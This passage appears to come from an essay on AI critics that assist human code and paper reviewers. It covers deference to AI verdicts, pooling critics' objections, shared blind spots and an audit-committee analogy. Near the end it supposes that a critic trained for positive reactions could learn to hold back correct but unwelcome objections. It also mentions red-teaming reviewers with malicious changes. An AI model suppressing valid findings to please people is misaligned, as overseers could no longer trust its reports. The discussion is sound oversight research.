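Reviewers who read the same critique may also stop being independent of one another. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a conference paper using one AI critique and gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four people are too few to prove anything, but we would expect a narrower range if they all relied on the same critique.

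How much people defer to an AI also depends on which parts of its output they see. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind had people judge whether sentences written by the Gemini model were accurate. An AI fact-checker had already assessed each sentence, and the researchers focused on 280 for which its confidence was low. It was right on only 60.5% of these. Separate groups saw different parts of the fact-checker's output.

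When the fact-checker was right, people who saw its reasoning and verdict were right about 86% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people without help. When it was wrong, they did significantly worse than people without help, so the overall gain was not significant. Showing another group only its search results and the quotations it had selected helped when it was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. This group was right 79.3% of the time when the fact-checker was right and 64.0% when it was wrong, compared with 71.3% and 61.5% for people without help.

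A critic that quotes a faulty line and supplies an input that makes the code fail gives this kind of evidence, whereas "this code is insecure, confidence 90%" is closer to a bare verdict. But the best presentation may change as reviewers improve. Jain and colleagues found that once people had practised the task, the evidence no longer helped significantly, and showing them the fact-checker's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate than they were when working alone.

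### When one valid objection is enough

In a committee that votes, the majority can overrule the one member who has noticed a flaw. Critics don't need to vote, because once a reviewer has confirmed an error, it doesn't matter how many critics missed it. Suppose three critics each find 40% of errors and miss errors independently. Together they find 78.4% of the errors (1 − 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). If the reviewer considered only objections that at least two critics had raised, that would fall to 35.2%, less than a single critic finds.

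Shared blind spots reduce the benefit of using several critics. If there are 30% of errors that none of the three can find, but each still finds 40% overall, together they find about 64%. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), Claude found textbook bugs every time, but AI reviewers were much less reliable on bugs that took knowledge of a particular field to recognise. One program used the wrong method to estimate a rate between two known ones. In all five attempts, the AI reviewer missed this, objected to an assumption about how the data was sorted, and declared the program correct. Running the same critic again would probably not have helped. A critic from another model family might have helped, since results varied between families, but the experiment included only five bugs that required specialist knowledge.

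Anthropic pools objections in this way, merging duplicate findings from its specialised reviewing agents before engineers see them. Clinton writes that such narrow reviewers don't share biases and blind spots. That is doubtful if they all run on the same model. Different instructions can make agents look in different places, but they may not help an agent recognise errors that are beyond the underlying model's abilities.

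Pooling several critics' objections gives the reviewer more false ones to rule out. If each of three critics raises two false objections per change and none overlap, the reviewer has six. A reviewer who accepts objections without checking them would do better with one critic than with three.

### Reporting to an audit committee

An AI critic is much like an auditor who reports to a board's audit committee. The auditor reads far more records than the committee could and reports what looks wrong, and the committee decides what to do about it. But the committee can question the auditor, while most critics leave a single written comment.

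Enron's auditors gave warnings so general that the directors had little to verify. If the auditors had named a particular deal and explained why its price looked unfair, a director could have asked for the approval form. But a director would still have had to ask, and Enron's directors did not follow up on several more specific leads.

Trębacz and colleagues worry that programmers will treat a review without comments as a guarantee of safety, much as Enron's directors treated their auditors' approval of the accounts. Suppose that 10% of changes contain a serious bug and that a critic finds 40% of these bugs and never raises a false alarm. Then 6.25% of the changes it doesn't comment on still contain a serious bug.

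A critic can face the same pressure to report less as an internal auditor whose promotion depends on the managers she audits, because the people who react to its comments are often those whose work it criticises. At OpenAI, over 80% of these reactions are positive. If a developer trained a critic to earn positive reactions, the critic might learn to avoid unwelcome objections, including correct ones. The developer therefore needs a measure of the critic's performance that does not depend on the programmers' approval. According to Clinton, Anthropic's security team tries to slip malicious changes past new AI reviewers, and people recheck a sample of the changes the reviewers approved, weighted towards the risky ones.
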